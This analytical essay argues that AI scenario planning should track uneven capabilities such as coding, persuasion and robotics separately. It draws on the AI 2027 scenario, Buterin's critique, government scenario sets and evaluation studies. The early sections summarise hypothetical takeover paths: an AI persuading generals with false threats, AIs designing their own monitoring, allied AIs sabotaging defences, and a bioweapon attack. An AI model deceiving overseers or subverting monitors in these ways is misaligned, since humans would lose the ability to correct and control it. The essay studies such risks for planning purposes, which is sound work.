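In *AI 2027*, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and surpasses the best people at every cognitive task by December. Robot production takes longer to grow, reaching a million a month only at the end of 2028. So for about a year, a vastly superhuman AI still needs people to build its factories.

Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence lowers the risk of losing control of AI, compared with a system that is good at everything. The scenario shows how this protection could fail. Displaced workers take well-paid jobs in special economic zones, where Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Agent-5 also convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, so they speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces. An AI that can't do physical work itself can still get it done if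 it can persuade or pay people to do it. The human builders would be a much stronger check on the AI if its ability to persuade also lagged.

Most of the warning signs appear inside OpenBrain, which keeps Agent-3 for its own use in the spring of 2027. The company had promised to show its models to the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only deployment outside the company, so the British government learns nothing. The public first hears of the next model, Agent-4, from the leaked memo. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using it.

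In the story, people's last plausible chance of keeping control comes in December 2027, a year before the robots are numerous. A planner who treated the arrival of capable robots as the deadline for precautions would set that deadline too late.

### Do the defences stand still?

Buterin mainly criticises *AI 2027* for giving the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly the same. In the scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by mid-2030 and kills most people with a dozen bioweapons. The scenario also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so Buterin asks why nobody has used such advanced science for protection.

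The story up to mid-2028 only partly supports him. Other AIs do improve: in July 2027 the trailing American companies release systems close to what OpenBrain had in January, and that autumn the Chinese company DeepCent is two or three months behind. New medicines arrive every week in 2028. But no defence develops outside the control of the leading AIs. In July 2027 testers find that a cheap version of Agent-3 could help amateurs design a bioweapon. The only protections in the story are that the model is hard to trick and that OpenBrain keeps the underlying files secure. The account of the following year mentions no programme to detect new pathogens or clean the air in buildings. OpenBrain also puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, and Agent-5 designs much of the system meant to monitor it.

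Kokotajlo sees no contradiction. As he recalls, the story doesn't specify what happens to rival companies, but he imagines that in 2028 the leading AIs and their owners absorb them, partner with them or put them out of business. The wonderful technologies then all come from AIs pursuing their own goals. That would explain the missing defences, but it also confirms that the published story omits a step its ending depends on.

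Buterin's own numbers need checking too. He estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, quick detection of infections threefold, and a mild boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. If the effects multiply, the total reduction is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin gives a range of 10- to 20-fold for the reduction in transmission and says this would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, and an outbreak shrinks only if that number falls below 1. An 18-fold reduction brings it to between 0.7 and 1, which is just enough. A tenfold reduction leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would keep spreading. An engineered virus might be worse than measles, but Buterin doesn't rely on a perfect defence. He argues that a good chance of the attack partly failing would deter an AI that already has a lot to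 lose.

He also sets three conditions for these defences to work. Local authorities must control physical security, the attacker must be unable to hack every defence at once, and the attacker must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Air filters are therefore worth much more if biological attacks become possible before mass persuasion than after it.

Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. In the comments under his reply, Tom Davidson answers that six months seems fine, because building physical infrastructure takes years. I think both could be right, depending on which abilities come first. A defender has time to catch up if the hostile AI needs its own factories to win, but slow construction doesn't help if the AI can win through software and persuasion.

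There may also be no friendly AI to catch up. Kokotajlo expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, so the leading companies would be those that hadn't done it. Another commenter, Abram Demski, adds that allied AIs could fail to produce a defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version. Davidson suggests asking human experts for their own 50 best ideas and checking which ones the AI left out. Kokotajlo doubts that the employees would agree on what an omission meant.

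Kokotajlo and Buterin are closer than this suggests. Kokotajlo accepts that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, that slower progress leaves more room for defence, and that it is a mistake to assume one dominant AI is the only way forward. He invited Buterin to write an alternative scenario, but predicted that Buterin would have trouble with the dates. In his view, nobody could build the protective tools until 2028, when the leading AI might already be working to undermine the people building them.

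### Advancing protective uses early

In a note she added to her talk, Toner writes that if all abilities rose together, it might make sense to wait for better AI before putting much effort into using it for biodefence, cyberdefence or safety research. But she warns that these uses could lag behind if progress stays uneven, unless people work to advance them now.

Suppose a government can pay either to repair hospital software or to install air filters and pathogen sensors. With a separate track for each ability, the government can see that the software repairs are urgent if hacking comes first. It can also see that the sensors may take so long to install that it has to order them before the danger is visible. Morris and colleagues similarly argue for watching which abilities are improving fastest, because this gives society time to strengthen the systems most at risk.

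### A threshold for each danger

AI developers already assess dangerous abilities separately. In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level on its cyber scale. The same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher threshold for new kinds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has another threshold for automating AI research. A company can therefore tighten its safeguards against one danger without deciding how capable the model is overall.

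Two companies produced these ratings by assessing their own models against different definitions, so the ratings don't show that AI is further ahead in hacking than in biology. The evidence for such judgements also differs between the two fields, because a tester can run a whole cyber attack on computers, whereas a biological threat involves laboratory work.

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its March 2026 paper, includes a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 14 hours. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed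 the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Results were much weaker on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system, where the best models in the March paper averaged fewer than two steps. All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The ranges also had no active defenders, so the results show how attack is progressing but not whether it is ahead of defence.

For biology, the best experiment is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work with help from AI models or from the internet alone on tasks that together resembled the laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

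| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only four people in one group and five in the other completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the chance of success. The trial suggests that the models' knowledge of biology was well ahead of their ability to help a beginner in the lab. However, it used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than Claude Opus 5.5, so its results don't contradict Anthropic's judgement. They also don't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

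### One cause behind several dangers

Separate thresholds can obscure the causes that different dangers share. In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 can hack because it has learned to code, and its broad scientific knowledge and ability to search the web could also make it useful to people designing bioweapons. A memo leaked in October 2027 describes a single model with alarming abilities in biology, persuasion and office work. The scenario's summary also lists superhuman strategy, hacking and weapons development together.

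Morris and colleagues give the best argument for using a single level to forecast danger. They point out that a catastrophic attack rarely depends on one narrow skill, because it takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. They therefore treat a rise in a model's general level, the floor beneath its peak abilities, as an early sign that dangerous peaks are becoming more likely. The general factor in benchmark scores partly supports this, though those benchmarks don't test persuasion or laboratory work.

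Anyone who monitors only a few risks could miss such a rise. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of how AI might enable a major terrorist attack, told the Harvard Gazette that companies and government institutes are mainly concerned with biological, chemical and cyber risks. A model might stay just below the thresholds for all three while becoming much better at planning and persuasion. Demski argues that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a method better than any people had thought to guard against.

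A model's general level doesn't indicate which danger will come first, and Morris and colleagues warn that anyone who tracks only that level could be surprised when one ability suddenly rises far above it. The general score is still useful for deciding when to test for specific dangers. If it jumps in a new model, the developer should repeat the tests for every dangerous ability, including those where the previous model was harmless.

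## Why do so many scenarios still use a single level?

Scenario authors have good reasons for using a single capability level. Many abilities depend on the same computing power, readers can compare only a few futures, and one number is easy to forecast and check. Some habits also favour a single level, such as the usual way of building scenarios, common definitions of human-level AI, and a taste for stories in which one force drives everything. The good reasons and the usual way of building scenarios are documented, but the influence of the other habits on authors is mostly conjecture.

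### Computing power, memory and comparison

More computing power and better algorithms improve many abilities at once. Within a family of language models, benchmark results rise steadily with the computing power used in training, so a forecast of that power gives an author some basis for assuming that abilities improve at the same pace. CFG estimates the largest training run in each of its scenarios, with its size initially growing 2.5 times a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5 times in the fastest. But CFG warns that runs of similar size can bring different gains, depending on the algorithms, the data and how developers divide computing power between stages of training. So a forecast of computing power doesn't show which abilities will improve most.

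Readers' memory is another constraint. In *Energy scenario choices*, Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues cite an estimate that the average person can hold about seven items in working memory, plus or minus two, and infer that even experts may be unable to compare many more scenarios than that. CFG limited itself to ten to avoid overwhelming its readers. This is a good reason to write few scenarios but a weaker reason to use a single level, because a set of four can include one future in which robots lead and another in which they trail. Readers then have more to remember about each scenario, though a title such as Digital-Only AI helps.

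A single quantity also makes scenarios easier to compare and score. CFG charts progress in automating AI research with RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven research tasks where the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. For the end of 2025, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 1.21, and CFG used the same figure for its fastest scenario. Such a figure is much easier to compare with later results than a phrase like "good judgement". However, CFG mentions a suspicion that the model o4-mini owed much of its high score to a single task, so even this narrow measure can hide uneven ability. CFG deliberately chose a method that allows more than two dimensions, yet its only chart of AI capability covers AI research.

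Using several tracks can also make an author seem to know more than they do. The OECD's nine scores look like measurements, although the paper calls them hypothetical. Judging which scores could occur together is even harder. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) review more than two dozen techniques in *The current state of scenario development* and consider it almost impossible to validly estimate how compatible every alternative is with every other. Nine indicators with five levels each would require 900 such judgements. But using a single level doesn't avoid these judgements. An author who gives robots and office software the same pace has already judged which levels go together, without telling the reader.

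### Methods that start from two axes

The most common way to build scenarios leaves little room to represent several AI abilities separately. Pierre Wack developed it at Shell in the 1970s, and a 1991 bestseller by Peter Schwartz made it popular. Planners list the forces that could shape the future, rank them by impact and uncertainty, and keep the top two. Each force becomes an axis with two extremes, and the four combinations of extremes become the scenarios.

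*N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) quotes a textbook in which the third force on the list is only a substitute. If planners using the textbook's method find one of the four combinations implausible, they conclude that the two forces are not independent. The suggested solution is to merge the two into one and use the third force for the free axis.

Suppose the labour ministry follows these instructions and chooses office software and robots as its axes. Someone objects that skilled robots alongside mediocre software are implausible, so the ministry merges the two into "AI capability" and uses the other axis for international cooperation. The merger removes the combination that seemed implausible, but it also removes good software with clumsy robots, which is roughly the present situation.

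This example shows how the method can produce a single level, but not that the method produced the scenario sets described earlier. GO-Science scores six uncertainties and CFG uses nine parameters, so neither was limited to two axes. The method may have influenced them indirectly, by accustoming planners to giving each large topic one axis, but this is conjecture.

There is better evidence that planners use the two-axis method partly out of habit. Bishop and colleagues praise it as easy to use and technically sound, but regret that most practitioners don't know it is one technique among many. They also consider it almost impossible to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions. The main alternative, morphological analysis, lets planners include any number of factors and build a scenario by choosing one state for each. Bishop and colleagues say it is less common because it is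 more complicated. Yet when they rated difficulty from 1 to 4, they gave morphological analysis 2.3 and the two-axis method 2.6.

Supporters also say that shared axes help a group align its different views of the future. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* gives reason to doubt this. It compares two interpretations of the method and finds that planners understand it in quite different ways. *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006) reports two years of observation at a Dutch planning institute, where the axes didn't unify the group as theorists claim, and three ideas of what the axes were for coexisted.

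Another drawback of offering scenarios with slow, medium and fast progress is that readers may just choose the middle one. Bishop and colleagues report that planners had stopped writing best, worst and middle cases because clients almost always chose the middle. Readers could do the same with GO-Science's three capability trajectories, but the OECD's four paces have no middle one.

Energy planners have also varied the pace of change while fixing everything else. Trutnevyte and colleagues studied twelve British exercises from 1978 to 2002 and found that authors tended to choose factors that people were debating at the time. In 1979 the government compared economic growth of 2 and 3 percent, but assumed high oil prices, energy conservation and little renewable energy in both cases. Planners could use the two cases to estimate how much energy the country would need, but not to test how a plan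 would fare if renewables spread quickly. Much of today's debate about AI concerns how soon it will reach human level, which may be why scenarios so often use the capability axis to represent pace.

### School grades, IQ and a single date

School grades and IQ are familiar summaries of ability that work fairly well for people, whose abilities tend to develop together. Aschenbrenner's chart of school stages applies the same shorthand to AI, where it is much less reliable. Nobody has measured how much such comparisons influence scenario authors.

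"Human level" has a related problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education, culture and the tools they use. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes 18 separate scales instead, each based on the proportion of people who would succeed. Nearly everyone succeeds at level 0, and the proportion falls by a factor of B with each level. If B were 10, one person in 100 would succeed at level 2 and one in 100,000 at level 5. A scenario writer could then give a level for each ability and say how many people can match it.

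Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often reduce a capability profile to one threshold. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) says a system must meet all its requirements at once to count as AGI, though meeting them doesn't prove that it is AGI. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid mistaking a collection of specialised skills for general intelligence. But the date when AI passes such a test depends only on the last requirement it meets. The table applies several possible definitions to the invented fixed-gap figures from the first section, in which every domain gains 7.5 points a year.

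| AI counts as human-level when | Time until then |
|---|---|
| Its best ability matches a professional | 8 months |
| Its average ability does | 4 years |
| Every ability except robotics does | 6 years |
| Every ability does | 8 years and 8 months |

All four dates describe the same progress. Toner observes that in recent years people have moved from defining AGI as AI that can do everything a person can to defining it as AI that can do just about all cognitive tasks. In the table, that change in definition alone makes the AGI date two years and eight months earlier. She finds AGI timelines unhelpful because people's definitions differ so much, and prefers to ask how crazy things will get and how soon.

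Writers can also use charts of software trends to forecast AI in general, as Bayesian Investor did by extending METR's time horizons to physical work. This one case doesn't show how often scenario authors make that mistake.

### Stories with one rising force

A story in which one force causes everything may also seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. One group judged an outcome alone, and another judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table also includes a question they asked students. All figures are geometric means.

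| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures in the last column should be no higher than those beside them, because an outcome can also occur without the added cause. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that applies the result to futurists, points out that each group saw only one version. The forecasters therefore can't have taken the shorter statement to mean a suspension without an invasion.

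People tend to overrate the probability of a detailed statement more when its details seem causally connected. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether it was more probable that Mr F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The longer statement can't be more probable, but 58 percent chose it. When it gave the age of another man, Mr G., instead, only 29 percent did.

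A story about a single rising capability level is full of such connections. AI becomes more intelligent, so it learns to persuade officials, so they let it build factories. In a story that tracks capabilities separately, robotics may stall for reasons unrelated to progress in coding. Readers might find the first story more convincing for the same reason that students preferred the statement about one man, but the experiments didn't compare these kinds of story, so this explanation is conjecture.

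A single level can also hide how many things have to happen. Suppose AI has a 70 percent chance of reaching expert level by 2030 in each of five domains. The chance that it does so in all five is 70 percent if the domains always rise together, but only about 17 percent if they are independent. Someone who writes that "AI reaches expert level" is making five claims, and the probability that all of them are true depends on how closely the domains are linked. A scenario that specifies five different levels is improbable too, but the reader can see all five claims.

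Tversky and Kahneman add that scenarios favour an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A break in present trends is the second kind of outcome. If each of the OECD's nine indicators had an independent 10 percent chance of breaking from its trend, there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one did, yet each particular break would look too unlikely to deserve a scenario.

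Scenario sets are for testing plans, so even an improbable scenario can be useful. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. But authors also judge plausibility when they choose which scenarios to keep. CFG discarded combinations that seemed implausible, inconsistent or irrelevant, and asked outside experts to look for plausible ones it had missed. Without such a check, authors could easily favour the scenarios that make the best stories.

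### The ladder of intelligence

The objection to a single scale predates the debate about jaggedness. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that there is no ladder of intelligence. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also argued that improving one kind of thinking makes others worse, so no single mind will do everything better than people, just as no single machine outdoes a person at every physical task.

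The squirrel example shows that it may be impossible to rank two minds, but it doesn't rule out one mind being better than another at everything. Later evidence also weakens the argument about trade-offs. If improving one ability usually weakened others, models that did well on one test would tend to do badly on the rest, but benchmark scores mostly rise together. Trade-offs may still exist between models of the same size.

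*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, uses baseball to show that superiority doesn't require a single scale. A centre fielder has to run, throw and hit. Every major-league player does all three far better than the essay's author, so they are better centre fielders however one weighs the skills. Similarly, an AI that surpassed people in every kind of thinking would be more intelligent than people, even if intelligence had many dimensions. A commenter objects that we know the skills of a centre fielder but may not know all those of intelligence. That makes it harder, though not impossible, to confirm that AI has surpassed people in everything.

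The best defence of using a single level for the distant future is that if AI eventually becomes far better than people at everything, differences between its skills will hardly affect the final outcome, even if it is a thousand times better at coding and only ten times better at plumbing. A single level may then be enough to ask whether people could control such systems, or whether anyone would still pay for human labour.

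The defence doesn't cover the years before then. In the invented fixed-gap figures, AI is better than people at some things and worse at others for eight years, and the ministry's retraining programme falls within that period. According to the same Princeton essay, machines will probably surpass people gradually, in one dimension after another, and the mixed state may last for quite a while.

Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but thinks that many people skip to that end point and neglect the turbulent transition towards it. She suggests, as a personal reflection rather than a finding, that their training may be partly responsible. Many come from computer science or mathematics, where they often study smooth curves that approach a limit, whereas she studied chemical engineering, which involves a lot of turbulent fluids.

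The defence also depends on the transition not changing the end point, but the order in which abilities arrive could determine whether people keep control. A single level is therefore safe to use for a long-run question only if every plausible order leads to the same answer.

Toner herself recommends asking people who doubt that AGI is possible what would happen if AI just kept getting better. This question treats AI as one rising quantity, which isn't detailed enough for a plan, but it is a good way to start a conversation because nobody has to agree on a definition first.

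### When progress disappoints

Advice that assumes smooth progress can lose credibility when progress is uneven. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) is mainly about plateaus over time, not gaps between domains. Leicht suggests that progress could pause because investors lose patience or because researchers have to switch to a new technical approach. Policymakers who had been told that dangers would grow steadily might then conclude that the warnings were false, and distrust both the proposed rules and the people who proposed them.

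Leicht thinks this would happen at a bad time. Chips would keep getting cheaper during the pause, and companies would keep building AI into their services. When progress resumed, it could be unusually fast, and new systems would spread quickly. He presents this as a risk and gives no past case of AI advisers losing credibility this way. No plateau has appeared in METR's software measurements since he wrote, but his argument also applies when one ability stalls and another advances.

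Suppose an adviser warns in 2026 that AI will reach expert level by 2028. By then, AI can break into well-defended networks, but robots still can't reliably insert a plug. Opponents can point to the robots and dismiss the whole warning, including the part about hacking, which came true. If the adviser had made separate forecasts, only the one about robots would have failed. Separate forecasts offer limited protection, though, because they create more chances to be wrong and critics may quote only the failures.

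Leicht advises policymakers to hedge their predictions, mention the possibility of plateaus, and give regulators the expertise and access to track what AI can do. For the labour ministry, that could mean paying a small team to test robots in real buildings every year, which would be useful whether robots stop improving or suddenly get better.

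## How can a scenario set follow several abilities and stay usable?

A scenario set can follow many abilities and stay usable if its writers choose only a few of the many possible futures to describe. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the predecessor of the June 2026 set, started from 27 uncertainties. The team grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Each became an axis with two extreme outcomes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13, and a vote by experts helped pick the final five.

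Only one of the five axes covered capability. At its upper end, AI acts without human input, including in the physical world, improves itself and sets its own goals. At its lower end, AI improves gradually at specific tasks under human oversight. An AI that programs brilliantly but can't control a robot fits neither end. Replacing this axis with separate ones for coding, science, persuasion, robotics and agency would make nine axes and 512 combinations. Rejecting the same share as before would leave 208. The original scenarios take about eight pages each, so a set that size would fill more than 1,600 pages. Finer levels would add even more combinations, since the OECD's nine indicators alone allow nearly two million profiles.

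Nobody has to write up every combination, so the problem is easier than these numbers make it look. The June 2026 set has six axes with five points each, or 15,625 combinations of scores, but only five scenarios. GO-Science called the two-ended axes "unrealistically binary" and used them only to narrow the choice, then put the detail back afterwards.

### Removing combinations that don't fit together

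GO-Science used morphological analysis to make the first cut, from 32 scenarios to 13. In this method, planners compare the possible states of the factors two at a time. If two states can't occur together, the planners drop every scenario that contains both.

Five two-ended axes require 40 such comparisons, because there are ten pairs of axes and four combinations of ends for each pair. Nine axes require 144. The number of comparisons grows much more slowly than the number of scenarios, which rises from 32 to 512. Rejecting one pair of ends removes a quarter of all the scenarios. The table applies three invented rules to the five AI domains, each of which can be weak or strong.

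| Rejected pair | Reason | Profiles left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 32 |
| Strong science, weak coding | Modern research depends on software | 24 |
| Strong agency, weak coding | An AI that works alone on a computer for weeks has to write code | 20 |
| Strong robotics, weak agency | A robot in a changing building has to plan many steps | 14 |

The last rule is the most doubtful. Deft robots could work under a person who plans each job, and the rule would remove this case before the labour ministry saw it. The case matters to the ministry because electricians might become robot supervisors instead of losing their jobs.

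GO-Science removed combinations that were incoherent or particularly implausible. Contradictions can be removed safely, but ruling out a combination because it seems implausible relies on a forecast and tends to exclude the surprises that a scenario set should include. Planners can reduce this risk by publishing the rejected pairs with reasons, so that experts such as robotics engineers can object. Comparing pairs also misses some contradictions, such as when a country can afford any two of three building programmes but not all three.

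### Four ways to describe five domains

Once the planners have a manageable number of profiles, they have to present them. The table compares four designs for the same five domains.

| Design | What the author writes | What the user can test |
|---|---|---|
| Common pace plus variants | Slow, medium and fast scenarios, plus a few in which one domain departs from its trend | The departures the author chose |
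| Common pace plus lags | Three paces, and how far each of the other four domains trails coding | Any change of pace or of one lag |
| Milestones with conditional probabilities | One yes-or-no milestone for each domain, and how likely it is if another has or hasn't happened | Any mixture of milestones, and how news about one affects the others |
| Single level, changed by the user | Three general descriptions of AI | Any change the user thinks of and works through |

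The OECD paper uses the first design. It is easy to read, but each variant is tied to one pace of progress. The Simple Robots variant appears only where progress slows, so a ministry that wants a scenario with better robots and continuing progress has to write its own.

### A common pace with a lag for each domain

Stating each ability's lag lets a scenario set follow several abilities with very few numbers. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster expects AI to reach professional level in coding after one year, persuasion after two, science after three, agency after four and robotics after eight. The fast pace halves these medium-pace waiting times, and the slow pace doubles them. The figures are invented, and dates refer to January unless otherwise noted in the table.

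| Domain | Lag behind coding, medium pace | Fast | Medium | Slow | Medium, but robotics stalls for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | | mid-2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Persuasion | 1 year | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | 2029 |
| Science | 2 years | mid-2028 | 2030 | 2033 | 2030 |
| Agency | 3 years | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 | 2031 |
| Robotics | 7 years | 2031 | 2035 | 2043 | 2040 |

Suppose office workers lose their jobs when AI reaches professional level in agency, and tradespeople lose theirs when it reaches that level in robotics. In reality, employers would take years to replace either group. The labour ministry's course lasts two years and starts when the office jobs go. A graduate has to work in a trade for at least five years to repay the cost of the course.

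| Pace | Years in the trade if robotics keeps to its lag | Years in the trade if robotics stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 7 |
| Slow | 6 | 11 |

If the robotics lag stays the same, the course is worthwhile only at the slow pace. If robotics stalls, the course is worthwhile at every pace, though only just at the fast one. A ministry that had varied only the pace would conclude that the value of retraining depends on slow progress, and would miss that it also depends on the gap between two abilities. Starting the course two years earlier would add two years to every figure, but without a stall that still isn't enough at the fast or medium pace.

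The opposite surprise is also easy to test. At the medium pace, if agency stalls for five years, it arrives in 2036, a year after robotics. The ministry would then be moving people out of office jobs and into the occupations that robots take over first.

The design doesn't show whether a stall in one domain would delay others. If reaching professional level in science includes running laboratory experiments, clumsy robots would delay science too, and the table's 2030 date for science would be wrong. The author therefore has to specify which domains depend on which, much as the OECD did in Forgetful AI when it lowered two other scores because of poor memory. Exact dates also suggest too much certainty. Giving a range for each lag would correct this and let the ministry find the shortest lag at which its course is still worthwhile.

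### Milestones and how they depend on each other

An author who doesn't want to assume that all abilities improve at the same pace can use separate milestones. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from early 2025, suggests several that the public could observe. They include whether training methods that work for maths extend to questions without clear right answers, whether AI can resist scams, and whether it can draft a marketing campaign from information scattered around a company. According to the post, nearly all its indicators should show major progress in 2026 if general AI is on a fast path.

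The post uses these milestones to choose between a slow scenario and a fast one. In both, AI becomes very good at self-contained maths and coding problems but gets stuck on messier work, such as setting a research agenda. In the fast scenario, a huge number of experiments soon gets it past this obstacle, while in the slow one the obstacle remains. Excellent maths scores are therefore no help in choosing between the two. The results so far are mixed, since models have become extremely strong at maths but did poorly on METR's tests of judgement. That outcome doesn't fit well into a choice between slow and fast, but tracking the milestones separately lets readers record one as reached and the other as not.

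The author still has to decide how the milestones are related. Suppose AI has a 40 percent chance of reaching professional level in agency by 2032, and the same chance in robotics. The table shows three ways to combine these invented figures.

| Outcome by 2032 | Identical tracks | Linked tracks | Independent tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 28% | 16% |
| Agency only | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Robotics only | 0% | 12% | 24% |
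| Neither | 60% | 48% | 36% |

In the middle column, robotics has a 70 percent chance of arriving if agency does and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. If those figures are right, there is a 12 percent chance that office jobs disappear and trades survive, which is the future the ministry designed its course for. Treating the tracks as identical rules that future out, while treating them as independent makes it look twice as likely as it is and lowers the estimated chance of losing both kinds of work from 28 percent to 16. Each ability has the same forecast in all three columns, so checking the forecasts one at a time would not reveal either mistake.

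Treating abilities as independent is a strong assumption, even though it avoids claiming that one ability causes another. It implies that news about one ability should never change a forecast for another. This is unlikely to be true, because domains share computing power, algorithms and investors.

A complete set of probabilities for five yes-or-no milestones needs 31 numbers, which is too many to estimate sensibly. If each milestone depends directly on at most one other, nine are enough.

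| Milestone by 2032 (invented) | Depends on | Chance if that happens | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | | 60% | |
| Science | Coding | 50% | 10% |
| Agency | Coding | 60% | 10% |
| Persuasion | Agency | 80% | 50% |
| Robotics | Agency | 70% | 20% |

(Coding depends on nothing else here, so its 60 percent is simply its overall chance.)

The chance of reaching the robotics milestone is still 40 percent overall, but it rises to 50 percent if AI reaches the coding milestone and to 70 percent if it reaches the agency milestone. Readers can see from these figures how strongly the author treats success in software as evidence about robotics.

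Such probabilities are hard to justify. GO-Science declines to say how likely its scenarios are, as do Hobbs and colleagues, who found that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions for 2030. Probabilities can also distract from the purpose of scenarios. For example, a ministry might ignore a future with a 12 percent chance even though preparing for it would cost little. Many authors would do better to use phrases such as "much more likely if", and to use numbers only to check that their own beliefs are consistent.

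### Letting users change one domain

A national set can instead keep a single capability level and let each department alter it. The June 2026 set makes this fairly easy. An annex describes its three capability trajectories without the politics and economics, so that they can be used on their own, and each description ends with a sentence or two about robots. The labour ministry could take the middle trajectory, in which robots are uncommon outside industry, and swap in the description of far more capable robots from the fastest trajectory.

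The change would then affect the rest of the scenario. In Transformation Economy, one of the two scenarios on the middle trajectory, displaced office workers eventually find worse-paid jobs in care, hospitality and construction, and new roles involve manual dexterity, physical presence or human contact. GO-Science writes that this shift may stabilise unemployment, though it also expects unemployment to keep rising without intervention. The better robots would put many of these jobs at risk too, leaving displaced workers with fewer safe jobs to move into. Unemployment would then be less likely to stabilise, so the ministry would have to revise that part as well.

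GO-Science recommends a method that suits this kind of change, which is to test a plan against shocks, including the end of a trend that people expect to continue. Its example of such a trend is large technology companies staying at or near the frontier, but the slow progress of robots would work as well. This method makes it harder for departments to share a baseline, which GO-Science also wants. If the labour ministry assumes a breakthrough in robotics and the transport ministry doesn't, their plans may contradict each other without either noticing, so departments would need to publish their changes in one place.

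### How the health department adapted the national set

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), by contrast, assumed high capability. It reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties for health and care. For instance, it took access to mean whether the health and care system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale and what dependencies this creates. It also broadened global cooperation to include whether the UK builds or buys its AI.

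DHSC then extended the three scenarios with the most capable AI (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) further into the future. For each, it examined the effects on the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and equity, and asked the same strategic questions about readiness, value and sovereignty, and competitive position. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and what they might mean for health and care. It analysed the transcripts by theme and used the results to refine the scenarios.

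This kept the exercise manageable, because three scenarios and five kinds of effect make only 15 combinations. Splitting each scenario into one version with clumsy robots and one with capable robots would have doubled the number of scenarios to six. Asking the same questions each time also made the comparison fair. But DHSC left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which AI progress slows, so it couldn't test what would happen to a hospital that had cut staff in expectation of AI that never arrived. The case study explains the method but doesn't report which policies the department changed, so it is evidence that departments can adapt a national set, but not that doing so improves their plans.

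### When to add a track

An ability deserves its own track if it could plausibly depart from the common trend and if that departure would change a decision. The table applies the second condition to three users, assuming that any of the five domains could depart from the trend.

| Track | Retraining office staff for trades | Protecting an election | Securing hospital software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Only for programmers | No | Yes |
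| Science | No | No | No |
| Persuasion | No | Yes | Only for scams aimed at staff |
| Robotics | Yes | No | No |
| Agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each user needs only two or three tracks. The labour ministry can track agency and robotics at two levels each, which gives four profiles, few enough to write up in full. Science can follow the common pace. A team writing a national set can't know every decision in advance, but it can ask departments which of their plans would fail if one ability stalled or jumped. In this example, agency matters to all three users, so merging it with another ability would be a poor choice.

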